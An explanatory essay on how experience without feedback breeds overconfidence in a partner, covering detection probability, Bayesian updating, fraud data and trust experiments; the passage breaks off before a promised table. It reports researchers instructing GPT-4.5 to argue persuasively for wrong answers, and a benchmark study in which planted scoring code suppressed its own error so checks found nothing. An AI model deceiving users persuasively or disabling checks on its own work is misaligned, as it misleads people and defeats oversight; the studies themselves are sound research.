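# Unjustified trust in a partner: how experience without evidence breeds overconfidence

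## Trust, reliance and evidence

Unjustified trust in a partner is confidence in a person or machine that goes beyond the evidence for it. It often develops through long experience with the partner. People work beside a colleague, follow an adviser or use a piece of software for years without noticing any problems, and conclude that the work is good. That conclusion is justified only if they would have noticed bad work. Engineers, psychologists, philosophers and fraud examiners have each studied parts of this problem, using different terms.

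Two managers, Joan and Peter, each run a small firm, and each has employed a bookkeeper for five years without any trouble. Every spring an outside auditor compares Joan's books with the bank statements, the invoices and the payroll. Nobody but Peter's bookkeeper has ever looked at his books. The bookkeeper pays the suppliers, reconciles the bank account and writes the monthly summary that Peter reads. Both managers will say, with equal confidence, that their bookkeeper is completely reliable. Only Joan has evidence for this, because the sixty summaries Peter has received were all written by the person whose care and honesty are in question.

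The bookkeeper is the *partner*, the person or machine whose work or advice someone depends on. An autopilot or a doctor can also be a partner. Both managers show *reliance*, which means acting as if the partner will do the task correctly. For instance, they sign tax returns based on figures they did not produce. Reliance usually comes from *trust*, the attitude of expecting the partner to do the task correctly. Philosophers disagree about what else trust involves.

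Trust and reliance do not always occur together. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of how people use automated systems, treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Their definition of trust covers both human and machine partners. An operator may trust a machine but leave it off because there is no time to turn it on. Peter could doubt his bookkeeper but rely on him anyway because he has nobody else. The philosopher Richard Holton, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, says that relying on something means planning around the supposition that it will happen, which a person can do despite having doubts. The distinction also has some experimental support. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, describe a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke in which information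 about an expert system helped users match their confidence to its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

*Reliability* is the proportion of tasks of a given kind that the partner does correctly. It is defined separately for each kind of task because a bookkeeper may get the payroll right every month and the sales tax wrong every quarter. Theft and carelessness both count as failures, because both make the books false.

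Both bookkeepers have a five-year *track record*, which is their past performance, whether or not anyone checked it. Only Joan's bookkeeper has *checked outcomes*, which are past tasks whose results somebody compared with the truth. The audits give Joan *feedback*, which is information about whether the work was correct. Peter's monthly summaries don't give him feedback, because an honest bookkeeper and a thief would both send him a tidy one. An observation is evidence of reliability only if it is more probable when the partner is reliable than when the partner is not. A clean audit meets that test because a thief is less likely to get one.

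Trust is *calibrated* when its level matches the partner's actual reliability, and it is overtrust when it exceeds it. Lee and See's examples of misplaced trust include the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Mehrotra and colleagues found no single definition of appropriate trust, and some early work compared a system's reliability with what users did rather than with what they felt. Under the definition used here, trust counts as calibrated however the match came about. If Peter trusts his bookkeeper highly and the bookkeeper happens to be excellent, Peter's trust is calibrated even if he has never opened the books.

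### True beliefs and grounded beliefs

The truth of the belief "my partner is reliable" depends on the partner, but whether the belief is well grounded depends on what the believer has had a chance to observe. "Well grounded" here means resting on good evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls trust of this kind "justified" and reserves "well-grounded" for trust in someone who is in fact trustworthy.

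Suppose Joan and Peter each believe that their bookkeeper is careful and honest. Joan's belief is true, and five audits have given her grounds for it. Peter never had grounds for his belief, and it is false, since his bookkeeper has spent two years paying invoices from a supplier that does not exist. These are the easy cases, because only the true belief has grounds.

If Peter's bookkeeper is as good as Joan's, Peter is right, but only by luck. His trust is blind, meaning that it would have been the same had the partner been unreliable. The English mathematician William Clifford built a famous argument on a similar case in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877). A shipowner is about to send out an emigrant ship that he knows is old and has often needed repairs. He has doubts and considers an expensive overhaul, but talks himself out of it by recalling how many voyages she has completed safely. Clifford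 argues that the owner is equally guilty whether the ship arrives or sinks, because he had no right to believe she was safe.

The shipowner has better evidence than Peter in one respect. A sinking would have been obvious, so each safe arrival was some evidence that the ship was seaworthy. But those voyages tested the hull when it was newer, and the owner had particular reasons to doubt its present condition. Peter's sixty quiet months provided even less of a test.

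Joan is unlucky, because she has decent evidence for a false belief. Her bookkeeper forges the documents that the auditor examines, so the audits come back clean. Real frauds also involve forged documents. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a report published every two years by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, covers 2,402 cases, gathered from its members, of people defrauding their own employers. External auditors had examined the financial statements of 83% of the victim organisations. Only 11% of the frauds involved no concealment. The perpetrator created false physical documents in 39% and altered real ones in 33%. Tips, internal audit and management review accounted for over 70% of first detections, and no other method, including external audit, accounted for more than about 5%.

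The sample behind these numbers contains only organisations where a fraud took place and came to light, so it leaves out the thefts that audits deterred and the many honest bookkeepers they correctly cleared. The numbers therefore don't show that audits are worthless. Within the sample, frauds lasted a median of 12 months in organisations with external audits and 15 months in those without. The gap was much wider for surprise audits, at 8 months with them and 16 without, though firms that pay for surprise audits probably differ from other firms in other ways that may explain part of it. Joan does have evidence, then, but a routine yearly audit is weaker evidence than she may suppose.

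Background checks provide even weaker evidence. In ACFE's sample, 64% of the victims had run one on the eventual perpetrator before hiring, and 88% of those checks turned up nothing. A clean check gave an employer some reason for trust, but since most of the perpetrators had no known history of fraud, it could do little to distinguish them from other hires.

### Two kinds of overconfidence

A manager can also be overconfident about a partner in two ways, and the difference affects what happens next. The distinction comes from Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), who noticed that psychologists had been using one word for several errors. Overestimation is an estimate that is too high, as when a student thinks that he got five quiz questions right and got three. Overprecision is too much certainty about an estimate, whatever the estimate is. In their formal version a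 person's belief is a spread of possible scores with a probability for each. Overestimation means that the average of the spread lies above the true score. Overprecision means that the spread is narrower than it ought to be. (They also describe a third error, overrating oneself relative to other people, which matters less for judging a partner.)

Suppose a bookkeeper gets 95% of entries right. A manager who puts the figure at 99% overestimates the bookkeeper's reliability. Another manager once spot-checked twenty entries, found one mistake and settled on 95%. But one mistake in twenty is consistent with almost any reliability from about 75% to nearly 100%. If this manager treats 95% as established and plans around it, that is overprecision, which is an error even though the figure is correct.

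Overprecision is harder to get rid of than overestimation. A manager who guesses too high but knows it is a guess will probably agree to an audit, which will bring the number down, while one who feels sure sees no reason to pay for an audit. Moore and Healy also found that, in the research literature, overestimation is common on hard tasks but turns into underestimation on easy ones, while overprecision is much more persistent. When researchers ask people for ranges that they are 90% sure contain the right answer, the ranges contain it less than half the time. These studies concern people's own scores and general knowledge, so applying them to a partner is an extension, although a fairly natural one.

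In their model, people's estimates should fall somewhere between what they expected beforehand and what they have since observed, staying closer to the expectation when the observations are poorer. Peter has observed almost nothing about the accuracy of his books, so his estimate after five years should be roughly what it was on the day he hired the bookkeeper. If it has risen, something other than evidence has raised it.

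Lack of evidence can also push estimates of trustworthiness down. In *Trust as a personal resource*, Fetchenhauer, Dunning and colleagues review experiments with a simple money game. One player can keep $10 or send it to an anonymous stranger, who receives $40 and either splits it evenly or keeps it all. About 75% of people in the stranger's position split the money, but participants underestimate this figure by about 20% to 30%. Fetchenhauer and colleagues attribute the error to lopsided feedback. People usually find out when they have trusted someone wrongly, but when they withhold trust they never learn what the other person would have done.

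In one of the experiments, participants watched videos of 56 strangers and decided whether to send each one the money. One group never learned what the strangers did, a second learned it only when they had sent the money, and a third learned it every time. Only the third group's pessimism went away, though all three had watched the same strangers.

### Where experience and evidence part

In the game, unlike in Peter's office, a player who sends $10 and gets nothing back knows at once that the stranger kept the money. Many failures in ordinary life are also easy to see. A colleague who misses a meeting is visibly absent, and a bad roofer's work leaks in the next heavy rain. When failures are this visible, each further month with a partner adds checked outcomes without anyone having to arrange the checks. The person who has known the partner longest then generally does know most, so it is sensible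 to treat length of experience as a sign of evidence. The psychologist Robin Hogarth, as reported in *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015), calls such settings "kind" because they give accurate and reliable feedback, and gives the weather forecaster as an example. In "wicked" settings, feedback is missing or biased. Years of work accumulate at the same pace in both, so people who judge by length of experience get no warning when it stops being a sign of evidence.

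Experience is a poor guide to a partner's reliability when failures are hidden or delayed. A thief hides them deliberately, but an honest bookkeeper who misunderstands a tax rule produces books that look just as orderly, and the error may surface only when the tax office writes. In ACFE's sample, the median fraud ran for 12 months before anyone caught it, and the median for financial statement fraud was 24 months. In 5% of cases, the fraud lasted more than five years, which is longer than Peter has had his bookkeeper. These figures exclude frauds that nobody found.

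Five quiet years are better evidence of a partner's honesty in a firm where people check the accounts and report problems. In the sample, 95% of the frauds came out within five years, mostly because an employee, customer or supplier reported something or because somebody reviewed the accounts. Peter has arranged for no review, so his quiet years tell him less than that figure suggests. If an unpaid supplier would telephone him, they are weak evidence that suppliers have been paid. The strength of such evidence depends on the *detection probability*, the chance that a failure, if it happens, comes to the notice of the person relying on the partner. For an invented supplier whose invoices are paid on time, that chance is close to zero.

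Rare failures cause trouble even for Joan. If a bookkeeper makes one ruinous mistake in every thousand monthly closings, about 94 of a hundred managers who each watched sixty closings with perfect attention would never see a mistake. Their experience is evidence that the bookkeeper does not make such mistakes every few months, but they could easily take it as evidence of greater reliability than that.

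Finally, the experience may come from different tasks than those now at stake. *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety* (Brooker, 2019) quotes the abstract of a later paper on kind and wicked settings, which distinguishes the setting where people acquire information from the setting where they apply it. Joan can learn little from five well-audited years of petty cash and payroll about how her bookkeeper would handle a bank loan or sole authority over payments. Yet people often earn larger tasks through a long record with small ones. The median loss in ACFE's cases rose from $50,000 when the perpetrator had been with the organisation for less than a year to $200,000 after more than ten years. Long-serving employees tend to hold more senior posts, with access to more money, which may explain much of the rise. The figures do not show whether long-serving employees steal more or less often than newcomers,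 because although most of the perpetrators had been there for five years or less, ACFE does not say how many honest employees had.

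## What an uneventful record proves

Peter's quiet months are evidence only to the extent that he would have heard about a failure. Let f be the probability that a partner fails a task, and let d be the detection probability. Peter notices a failure on a given task only if the bookkeeper fails and the failure then comes to Peter's attention, and the probability of both is f × d. The probability that he notices nothing on that task is therefore 1 − fd. If the tasks are alike and independent of one another, the probability that he notices nothing in n tasks is

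(1 − fd)^n

Suppose a good bookkeeper fails 1% of tasks, a bad one fails 20%, and Peter has had 50 quiet tasks. If he notices every failure (d = 1), the probability of such a run is 0.99^50, or about 61%, with the good bookkeeper and 0.8^50, or about 1 in 70,000, with the bad one. The quiet run is therefore about 42,000 times more probable with the good bookkeeper than with the bad one. This ratio of the two probabilities is called the *likelihood ratio*.

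Now suppose Peter notices only one failure in twenty (d = 5%). The bad bookkeeper still gets about ten of the 50 tasks wrong, but Peter notices only 0.5 of them on average. The quiet run has a probability of about 61% with the bad bookkeeper and 98% with the good one, so the ratio falls to 1.6. If he never notices failures, both bookkeepers are certain to produce a quiet run, so the ratio is 1 and the run is no evidence of which one he has.

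Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs, multiplies the odds before the observation by the likelihood ratio to get the odds after it. The last column of the table shows the resulting degrees of belief if Peter began with even odds.

| Detection probability | Chance of 50 quiet tasks, good partner | Chance of 50 quiet tasks, bad partner | Likelihood ratio | Belief that the partner is good |
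|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 61% | 0.0014% | about 42,000 | over 99.99% |
| 50% | 78% | 0.5% | about 150 | 99% |
| 20% | 90% | 13% | 7 | 87% |
| 5% | 98% | 61% | 1.6 | 62% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 1 | 50% |

In every row, Peter remembers fifty tasks and no trouble, so he can't work out which row he is in by thinking harder about how well things have gone. He has to know something about how he would learn of any failures.

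A longer record helps if the detection probability, d, is above zero, but slowly. At 5% detection, Peter would need about 1,100 quiet tasks to match 50 that he had watched perfectly. Roughly, n quiet tasks provide as much evidence as n × d checked ones, so his 50 provide as much as two or three. If d is zero, quiet tasks provide no evidence, however many there are.

The table also favours Peter by using the same detection probability for both bookkeepers. Suppose instead that half of an honest bookkeeper's mistakes come to light, while a thief conceals everything. Fifty quiet tasks then have a probability of 78% with the honest bookkeeper and 100% with the thief, so the ratio is below 1 and the quiet is slight evidence that the bookkeeper is a thief.

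Peter's problem differs from the problem of induction, which David Hume raised in the eighteenth century when he argued that no amount of past experience proves that the future will resemble the past. Bertrand Russell later illustrated Hume's point with a chicken whose owner feeds it every day until the day he wrings its neck. The chicken had seen every feeding, so it was right about the past and wrong only about the future. Peter doesn't know what happened in the past either, but he could find out by having someone check the books.

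### Updating an estimate

Real partners are not simply good or bad, and a manager usually wants an estimate of reliability rather than a choice between two types. The usual method is Beta–Bernoulli updating, named after the mathematical curve that represents the belief and the yes-or-no outcomes that change it. It needs a starting estimate, p0, and a weight, S, which is the number of observed tasks the starting estimate is worth. After c checked successes and k checked failures, the new estimate is

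(S × p0 + c) / (S + c + k)

If Peter started with an estimate of 70% and a weight of 10, he began as though he had seen seven successes and three failures. Suppose the bookkeeper has since done 50 tasks, and someone checked five of them and found no errors. Counting only the checked tasks gives (7 + 5) / 15, or 80%. If Peter counts all 50 as successes because nothing went wrong, he gets (7 + 50) / 60, or 95%.

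The miscount also makes Peter too certain. The standard deviation, which measures how widely a belief spreads around its average, is about 10 percentage points for the estimate of 0.80 and about 3 for the estimate of 0.95. The miscount therefore leads to both overestimation and overprecision, two errors that Moore and Healy distinguish. A manager who checked all 50 tasks and found one mistake would arrive at 0.93, so Peter ends up more confident than she does because he didn't check.

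Counting unchecked tasks as zero is slightly too strict if some of their failures would have surfaced anyway, and the n × d guide then gives a fairer figure. The five checks should count for less if the bookkeeper chose which five to show.

The formula is a standard for what the evidence supports, and people often depart from it. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) used it as a benchmark for 240 people who worked with an AI system on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. The researchers set S to 10 for many participants whose own answers did not yield a usable weight. Participants learned after every task whether the AI had been right, yet 67% of the time their stated belief about it did not change. Biswas and colleagues caution that some of this may be rounding.

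### How bad a partner with a clean record could be

A starting estimate is partly a matter of judgement. Someone who would rather avoid it can ask how high the failure rate could be without making the clean record very surprising. Suppose that n checks would each have caught any failure, and all came back clean. If "very surprising" means a probability below 5%, the highest rate still in play is the one at which (1 − f)^n equals 0.05. Solving for f gives

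1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 50 clean checks, the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate is about 6%. After five it is about 45%, so a bookkeeper who passed all five could still be getting nearly half of the entries wrong.

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend a shortcut to surgeons, which they credit to Hanley. If n cases have passed without an adverse event, and n is above 30, the risk could still be as high as 3/n. They had in mind surgeons who have never had a disastrous complication with a procedure and may be tempted to think it carries no such risk. *Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* has a similar example, in which a hospital short of heart monitors moves low-risk patients to ordinary beds and sees no cardiac arrests among the first 100. By the shortcut, the risk could still be as high as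 3%.

A "95% confidence" bound of 6% means that if the failure rate were any higher, a clean record would have had at most a 5% chance of occurring, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. People easily misread it as a 95% chance that the failure rate is below 6%. Calculating that probability requires a starting belief about the partner.

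The bound also assumes that every check works. If Peter just went 50 tasks without noticing a failure, the 6% limit applies to fd, the rate of failures he notices. To get a limit on f, he has to divide by d. At 5% detection the result is above 100%, so the record doesn't rule out any failure rate. Even if the bookkeeper got every task wrong, there would be about an 8% chance that Peter noticed no failures in 50 tasks.

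### When failures must be very rare

A 6% failure rate may be tolerable in handling petty cash, but aircraft software must meet a far stricter standard. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) discuss the common requirement that civil aircraft have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

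If a program has run for t hours without failing, and the tester knows nothing else about it, there is an even chance that it will run for at least another t hours before failing. A thousand failure-free hours therefore give an even chance of a thousand more. An even chance of a billion more requires a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years. Running many copies at once shortens the wait, but few projects could run enough copies to finish the test before an aircraft enters service.

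A developer's reputation doesn't supply the missing evidence either. If a method of building software has succeeded n times out of n, with no other evidence about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability of another success at (n + 1) / (n + 2). This is the same updating formula, with a starting estimate of one half and a weight of two. After eight successes in a row, there is still a one in ten chance that the next product falls short. Each success also counts only if somebody established that the product was as reliable as required, which hardly anyone does.

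*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock of the research institute RAND, applied the clean-record bound to self-driving cars. In 2013, crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car's death rate is no higher, a company would have to drive it 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, rather than only showing that it is below a limit, would take about 8.8 billion miles if the rate were similar to that of human drivers.

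The smaller target, 275 million miles, now looks within reach. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, passed 200 million miles without a human driver in February 2026. But 275 million miles is enough only if nobody dies. The calculation also treats every mile as a test of the same unchanging car, while companies keep updating their software and expanding to new places.

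More common failures are much easier to assess. Kalra and Paddock found that a few million failure-free miles would be enough to assess injuries or crashes in general. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises a comparison by Kusano and colleagues, who found that over 7.1 million miles, Waymo's cars had 80% fewer reported-injury crashes per mile than human drivers. This gives some reason to expect fewer deaths too, provided that whatever prevents the injuries also prevents deadly crashes.

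Detection matters in these comparisons too, because many crashes by human drivers go unreported. Human drivers have 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, but Kalra and Paddock also use an estimate of 382 that includes unreported crashes. Comparing the cars against only the reported figure makes human drivers look about twice as safe as they probably are.

Other evidence can reduce the number of miles needed. Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference, in which an assessor states only as much prior belief as the evidence justifies, for example "I am 90% sure that this car meets its design target." The method then uses whichever complete starting belief consistent with that statement leaves the least confidence at the end. Suppose the design target is one death per 10 billion miles. By their formula, an assessor who starts out 90% sure that the car meets it needs about 69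 million miles without a death to be 95% sure that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. One who starts out 50% sure needs about 273 million, almost exactly the RAND figure. The reduction comes entirely from the starting belief, which has to rest on something other than the miles, such as proofs or tests of the car's emergency braking system.

### When a record is too quiet

So far Peter has known his detection probability. In practice he would be guessing, and this changes the result in an odd way.

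Suppose Peter is 90% sure he would notice every failure, but thinks there is a 10% chance he would notice none. He starts with even odds between the good bookkeeper and the bad one. After about two dozen quiet tasks, he should be 89% sure he has the good one. After 50 he should be slightly less sure, at 87%, and after 500 only about 51% sure. Even the good bookkeeper fails 1% of the time and would have made about five mistakes by then. If Peter has seen none of them, the most likely explanation is that he can't see mistakes, in which case the record is worthless. If he had noticed exactly one mistake in the first 50 tasks, he should have been more than 99.9% sure he had the good bookkeeper, because that mistake would have shown that he can see them.

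Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found the same pattern in software testing when the assessor has some doubt about whether the test results are independent. As failure-free tests accumulate, the confidence the assessor can justify rises for a while and then declines, because the results fit increasingly well with explanations other than high reliability. The tests may all be easy, or the procedure for judging them may be missing failures. A few observed failures can rule out the most extreme of these explanations and let confidence grow again, although each failure also greatly increases the testing required.

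Very small doubts can have large effects. In one of their examples, a program passes 100,000 tests. An assessor who is certain that the results are independent can claim, with 99% confidence, that the program fails less than about once in 21,000 uses. If the assessor instead sees a 0.35% chance that the results tend to succeed or fail together, the claim weakens to less than one failure in ten uses. These are worst-case figures, and a less cautious method would show a smaller drop. Their companion paper, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), likewise limits its warning about "seriously misplaced confidence" to the worst case.

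An important exception is a system simple enough that it might contain no faults at all, as might be true of some nuclear shutdown systems. The absence of faults is then also a good explanation for an uneventful record, however long. Salako and Zhao show that confidence in such a system does not decline, though it levels off short of certainty. Few people would claim that a bookkeeper, or a car that relies on machine learning, might be free of faults.

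### "If failures mattered, I would have noticed"

Peter may grant that he would miss small slips but reply that, since he runs the firm, he would surely have noticed anything serious. He is then claiming that d is close to 1 for the failures that do real harm. If he is right, his five uneventful years are good evidence that there were few such failures.

For some failures he is right. If the bookkeeper forgot to pay the wages, the staff would complain to Peter the next morning, and he could trace the mistake to the partner. Because the harm would be so prompt and visible, sixty months without a complaint show that the chance of missing payroll in a given month is probably below 5%. Uneventful rides in a self-driving car similarly give a passenger evidence about how likely it is to hit a wall.

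An uneventful record is weak evidence when harm can come late. A tax error, for example, may surface only when the tax office writes. Software faults can take far longer to show. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time. A user who has had no trouble in ten years has learned almost nothing about whether the software contains such a fault.

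Harm may also go unseen because nobody makes the comparison that would reveal it. Peter sees the money in the account, but not the money that would have been there without the invented supplier. The same difficulty arises with a safety monitor that brakes a car when it predicts danger. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) points out that a safe outcome after braking doesn't show that the braking was necessary. To find out, analysts have to reconstruct from recorded data what would have happened without it, and the answer depends on their model.

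Sometimes the failure also disables whatever would have revealed it. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted defects in the scoring code of a benchmark for AI agents to test whether automatic checks would catch them. One defect made the scoring code suppress its own error. The check meant to catch it then had nothing to examine and recorded "not applicable" instead of a violation. Anyone who judged the results by counting violations would have taken this for a good result.

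Finally, Peter may notice the harm and blame something else. If cash is short every autumn, he can blame customers who pay late. If a doctor misses a diagnosis and the patient gets worse, the family can blame the illness. In both cases people see the damage but don't count it against the partner.

Harm that Peter never notices can still matter. If the bookkeeper takes $1,000 a month, Peter is $60,000 poorer after five years whether he finds out or not. Serious failures can also stay hidden, because some do no harm until the owner needs the thing that failed. Backup software may report "completed" every night for five years while saving files that nobody can open, and the owner will discover this only when the original disk fails.

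## Advice whose outcome is never shown

People who take advice often never learn whether it was right, whereas the owner of a faulty backup discovers the fault when the disk fails. If Peter's bookkeeper tells him to lease a van rather than buy one, Peter will find out what the lease costs but not what buying would have cost.

In 1978 the psychologists Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth asked why people have so much confidence in their own judgement when a growing body of research had found it to be poor. Part of the answer is that people usually make a judgement in order to choose an action, and the action determines which outcomes they see. Suppose an employer hires 40 of 100 applicants, and 30 of the 40 do well. He may conclude that he is a good judge of people. But if 75 of the 100 would have done well, he could have matched that result by choosing at random. To find out, he would need to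 know how the 60 people he rejected would have done, and people seldom look for evidence that could prove them wrong.

### Filling in the missing outcomes

People who never learn how a case ended may still remember an outcome for it. In *Constructivist Coding*, Elwin, Juslin and colleagues (2007) proposed that people construct the missing outcome from what they know about the task and store it in memory. *What is coded into memory in the absence of outcome feedback?* (2010) describes three experiments in which participants learned the outcomes of only some cases. The results supported the idea that people fill each gap with the outcome they think most likely. Olsson and Juslin (2002), in *Experience and Pseudo-Experience*, had already looked for a similar effect in people who got no feedback at all, and "pseudo-experience" is a good name for what such people accumulate.

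Filling in the missing outcomes can be useful. In the experiment by Elwin and colleagues, people who had learned from selective feedback performed no worse for it. The employer's case suggests why. Suppose he is a good judge, and only 15 of the 60 people he rejected would have done well, so that 45 of the 100 applicants were suitable. If he remembers only the people he hired, he will think that 75% of applicants are suitable. If he also stores all 60 rejections as failures, he will think that 30% are, which is too low but closer to the correct 45%.

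With a trusted partner, however, the most likely outcome is success, so people who fill in the gaps this way will credit the partner with successes that nobody saw. Suppose Peter again starts with an estimate of 70% and a weight of ten, this time for his bookkeeper's tax advice. The bookkeeper tells him to claim a certain allowance. Peter can't judge the advice himself, so he follows it, and nobody ever tells him whether it was correct. Since he thinks it was probably right, he remembers it as right. He now remembers the equivalent of eight successes in eleven tasks, or 73%, so he trusts the next piece of advice slightly more. After 50 rounds he has reached 95% without learning anything about the bookkeeper, just as he did by counting 50 unchecked tasks as successes. A manager who started at 40% and remembered every unseen outcome as a failure would have fallen to 7%, also without learning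 anything about the bookkeeper.

A milder version of the same habit does not change the estimate but makes it harder to shift. If Peter remembers 70% of the unseen advice as right and 30% as wrong, his estimate stays at 70%, but its standard deviation shrinks from about 14 percentage points to about 6. One checked failure would have lowered his original estimate to 64%, but now it lowers the estimate only to 69%.

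The experiments on constructivist coding used simple decision tasks, so it is a guess that their results apply to trust in a partner. If people do use the strong form of this coding with a partner, their trust should climb even without feedback. A recent set of experiments tracked trust when people got no feedback.

### Five conversations with an adviser

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave psychology students 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. The students got about half of them right. Each student then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor", for up to five minutes per question, and answered them again. The advisor was OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false claims. They also warned the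 students that the advisor might not always be correct.

In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's original answer, on a question the student had felt unsure about. How often students gave in then shows how much the adviser's record had affected their reliance on it. The researchers revealed the correct answer after every conversation in Experiment 1, which had 123 students, but never in Experiment 2, which had 128.

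| Adviser's record in the first four conversations | Won the last disagreement, with feedback | Won the last disagreement, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 100% correct | 95% | 90% |
| 50% correct | 80% | 88% |
| 0% correct | 61% | 89% |

When students received feedback, they relied more on an adviser that had always been right than on one that had always been wrong. They still gave in to the always-wrong adviser 61% of the time, compared with about 40% expected by chance given how unsure they were of their answers. Yet they rated their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at an average of only 2.5 out of 7, so many of them had relied on an adviser they did not trust.

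Without feedback, an adviser's record had no visible effect on whose advice students took. Jones and colleagues had predicted that students would pick up indirect signs of unreliability over four conversations. To some extent the students did, as they estimated that the always-right adviser had made fewer errors than the others.

The two experiments took place at different times, so the students might have differed. Experiment 3 dealt with this by randomly assigning 420 students to receive feedback or not. The adviser also had a harder task on the last question, which was to talk each student out of the correct answer they had given most confidently (95% confidence on average). With feedback, the always-right adviser succeeded 67% of the time and the always-wrong adviser 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

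About half of the students in Experiment 3 had no conversations and saw only a one-line message stating an answer. These hints persuaded far fewer people, but the pattern was similar. With feedback, students followed hints from the always-right source 25% of the time and hints from the always-wrong source 6% of the time. Without feedback, the rates were 19% and 16%. Students apparently needed feedback to learn a source's record, whether or not they could question the source.

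It is unclear how far these results apply to someone like Peter. The students all attended one American university and earned nothing for correct answers. Five short conversations, often little more than a minute each, cannot show how trust develops over five years. The researchers also told GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn, to be as persuasive as possible. A partner who makes honest mistakes may argue for them less skilfully. The direct comparison between feedback and no feedback is stronger, because random assignment in Experiment 3 rules out most other explanations for the difference.

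### Trust that starts high

In Experiment 2, the students' willingness to follow the adviser was high in the first conversation and showed no systematic change after that. They brought their trust with them, and experience without feedback did not correct it. This is evidence against the strong form of constructivist coding, at least over a few conversations, but it is compatible with the milder form, in which people become more certain without becoming more trusting.

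Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisers "is lost rather than gained", but their data suggest that confirmed successes can raise trust when it has room to grow. In Experiment 3, students followed the always-right adviser 67% of the time if they had seen its answers confirmed and 38% if they had not. Experiment 4, in which everyone received feedback, tested the question directly. An AI adviser won 83% of disagreements in the first conversation and, after a perfect record, 90% in the last. This rise could be due to chance, but the first figure was inflated because the adviser was more often right at that stage. A fairer comparison gave a rise from 74% to 90%, though this result depended on the choice of baseline.

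A high starting point can be reasonable. The students were getting half the questions wrong, and the model could answer them correctly when nobody told it to mislead. The students in Experiment 2 also had little evidence for changing their minds about an adviser. Each had been equally sure of four answers, two right and two wrong. The always-right adviser agreed with the right answers and disputed the wrong ones, and the always-wrong adviser did the reverse, so both agreed with the student twice and disagreed twice.

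The remaining clue was the quality of the adviser's arguments, and students responded to it. In the first conversations of Experiments 1 and 2, before the adviser had any track record, it won 84% of disagreements when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. But students who had resisted its false claims were no more sceptical of it later. Jones and colleagues suggest that these students felt sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

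Timothy Levine, who studies deception, offers one explanation for the high starting point. In his truth-default theory, people ordinarily believe what others tell them, and don't even consider that it may be false until something makes them suspicious. This habit usually serves them well because most of what people say to one another is honest. But it also means they keep believing a fluent but mistaken adviser if nothing arouses their suspicion. The theory is mainly about lies, though, and Peter's bookkeeper may be mistaken rather than lying. It also can't explain why some advisers start with much more influence than others.

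People may also expect machines not to make mistakes. Automation researchers have often found that users expect near-perfect performance at first and lose trust sharply when they see an error. Experiment 4 seems at first to support this. Its participants were paid American adults who talked either to GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, or to another participant whom the researchers had told to argue for a given answer. In the first conversation, the AI won 83% of disagreements and human advisers won 50%. In the last conversation, the AI won 90% if its record was perfect and 55% if it had been right half the time. Human advisers won 51% and 45%, so their record made little difference.

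But the human advisers were not experts. They often had to argue against their own answers, and even when defending a true claim, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. One said that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. A good record may not have made such poor explanations more persuasive. The researchers also didn't tell participants whether their adviser was human. About half of those who had a human adviser thought it was an AI, and they gave in about as often as those who realised it was a person. They should have given in more often if the results were due to a belief that machines don't make mistakes.

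### Agreement as a substitute for feedback

People who get no feedback can still compare a partner's answers with their own. Lu and Yin (2021, cited by Biswas and colleagues) found that people with little feedback about a computer model use rules of thumb, which can make them rely on it too much or too little. The main rule was to trust the model more if it agreed with them on questions where they felt confident. Pescetelli and Yeung (2021) found something similar with other kinds of advice. According to Jones and colleagues, participants without feedback learned to tell better advisers from worse ones because they came to trust those who confidently agreed with them. This worked to the extent that the answers they agreed on were correct.

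How much a person can learn about an adviser from agreeing with them depends on how often the person is right. Suppose Peter is choosing between two advisers on questions with two possible answers. The good adviser is right 90% of the time, and the bad one guesses and is right 50% of the time. Peter and an adviser agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their mistakes are independent and Peter is right 80% of the time, he agrees with the good adviser on 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%, of questions and with the bad one on 50%, so each agreement is about 1.5 times as likely with the good adviser. The table shows how this likelihood ratio changes with Peter's accuracy.

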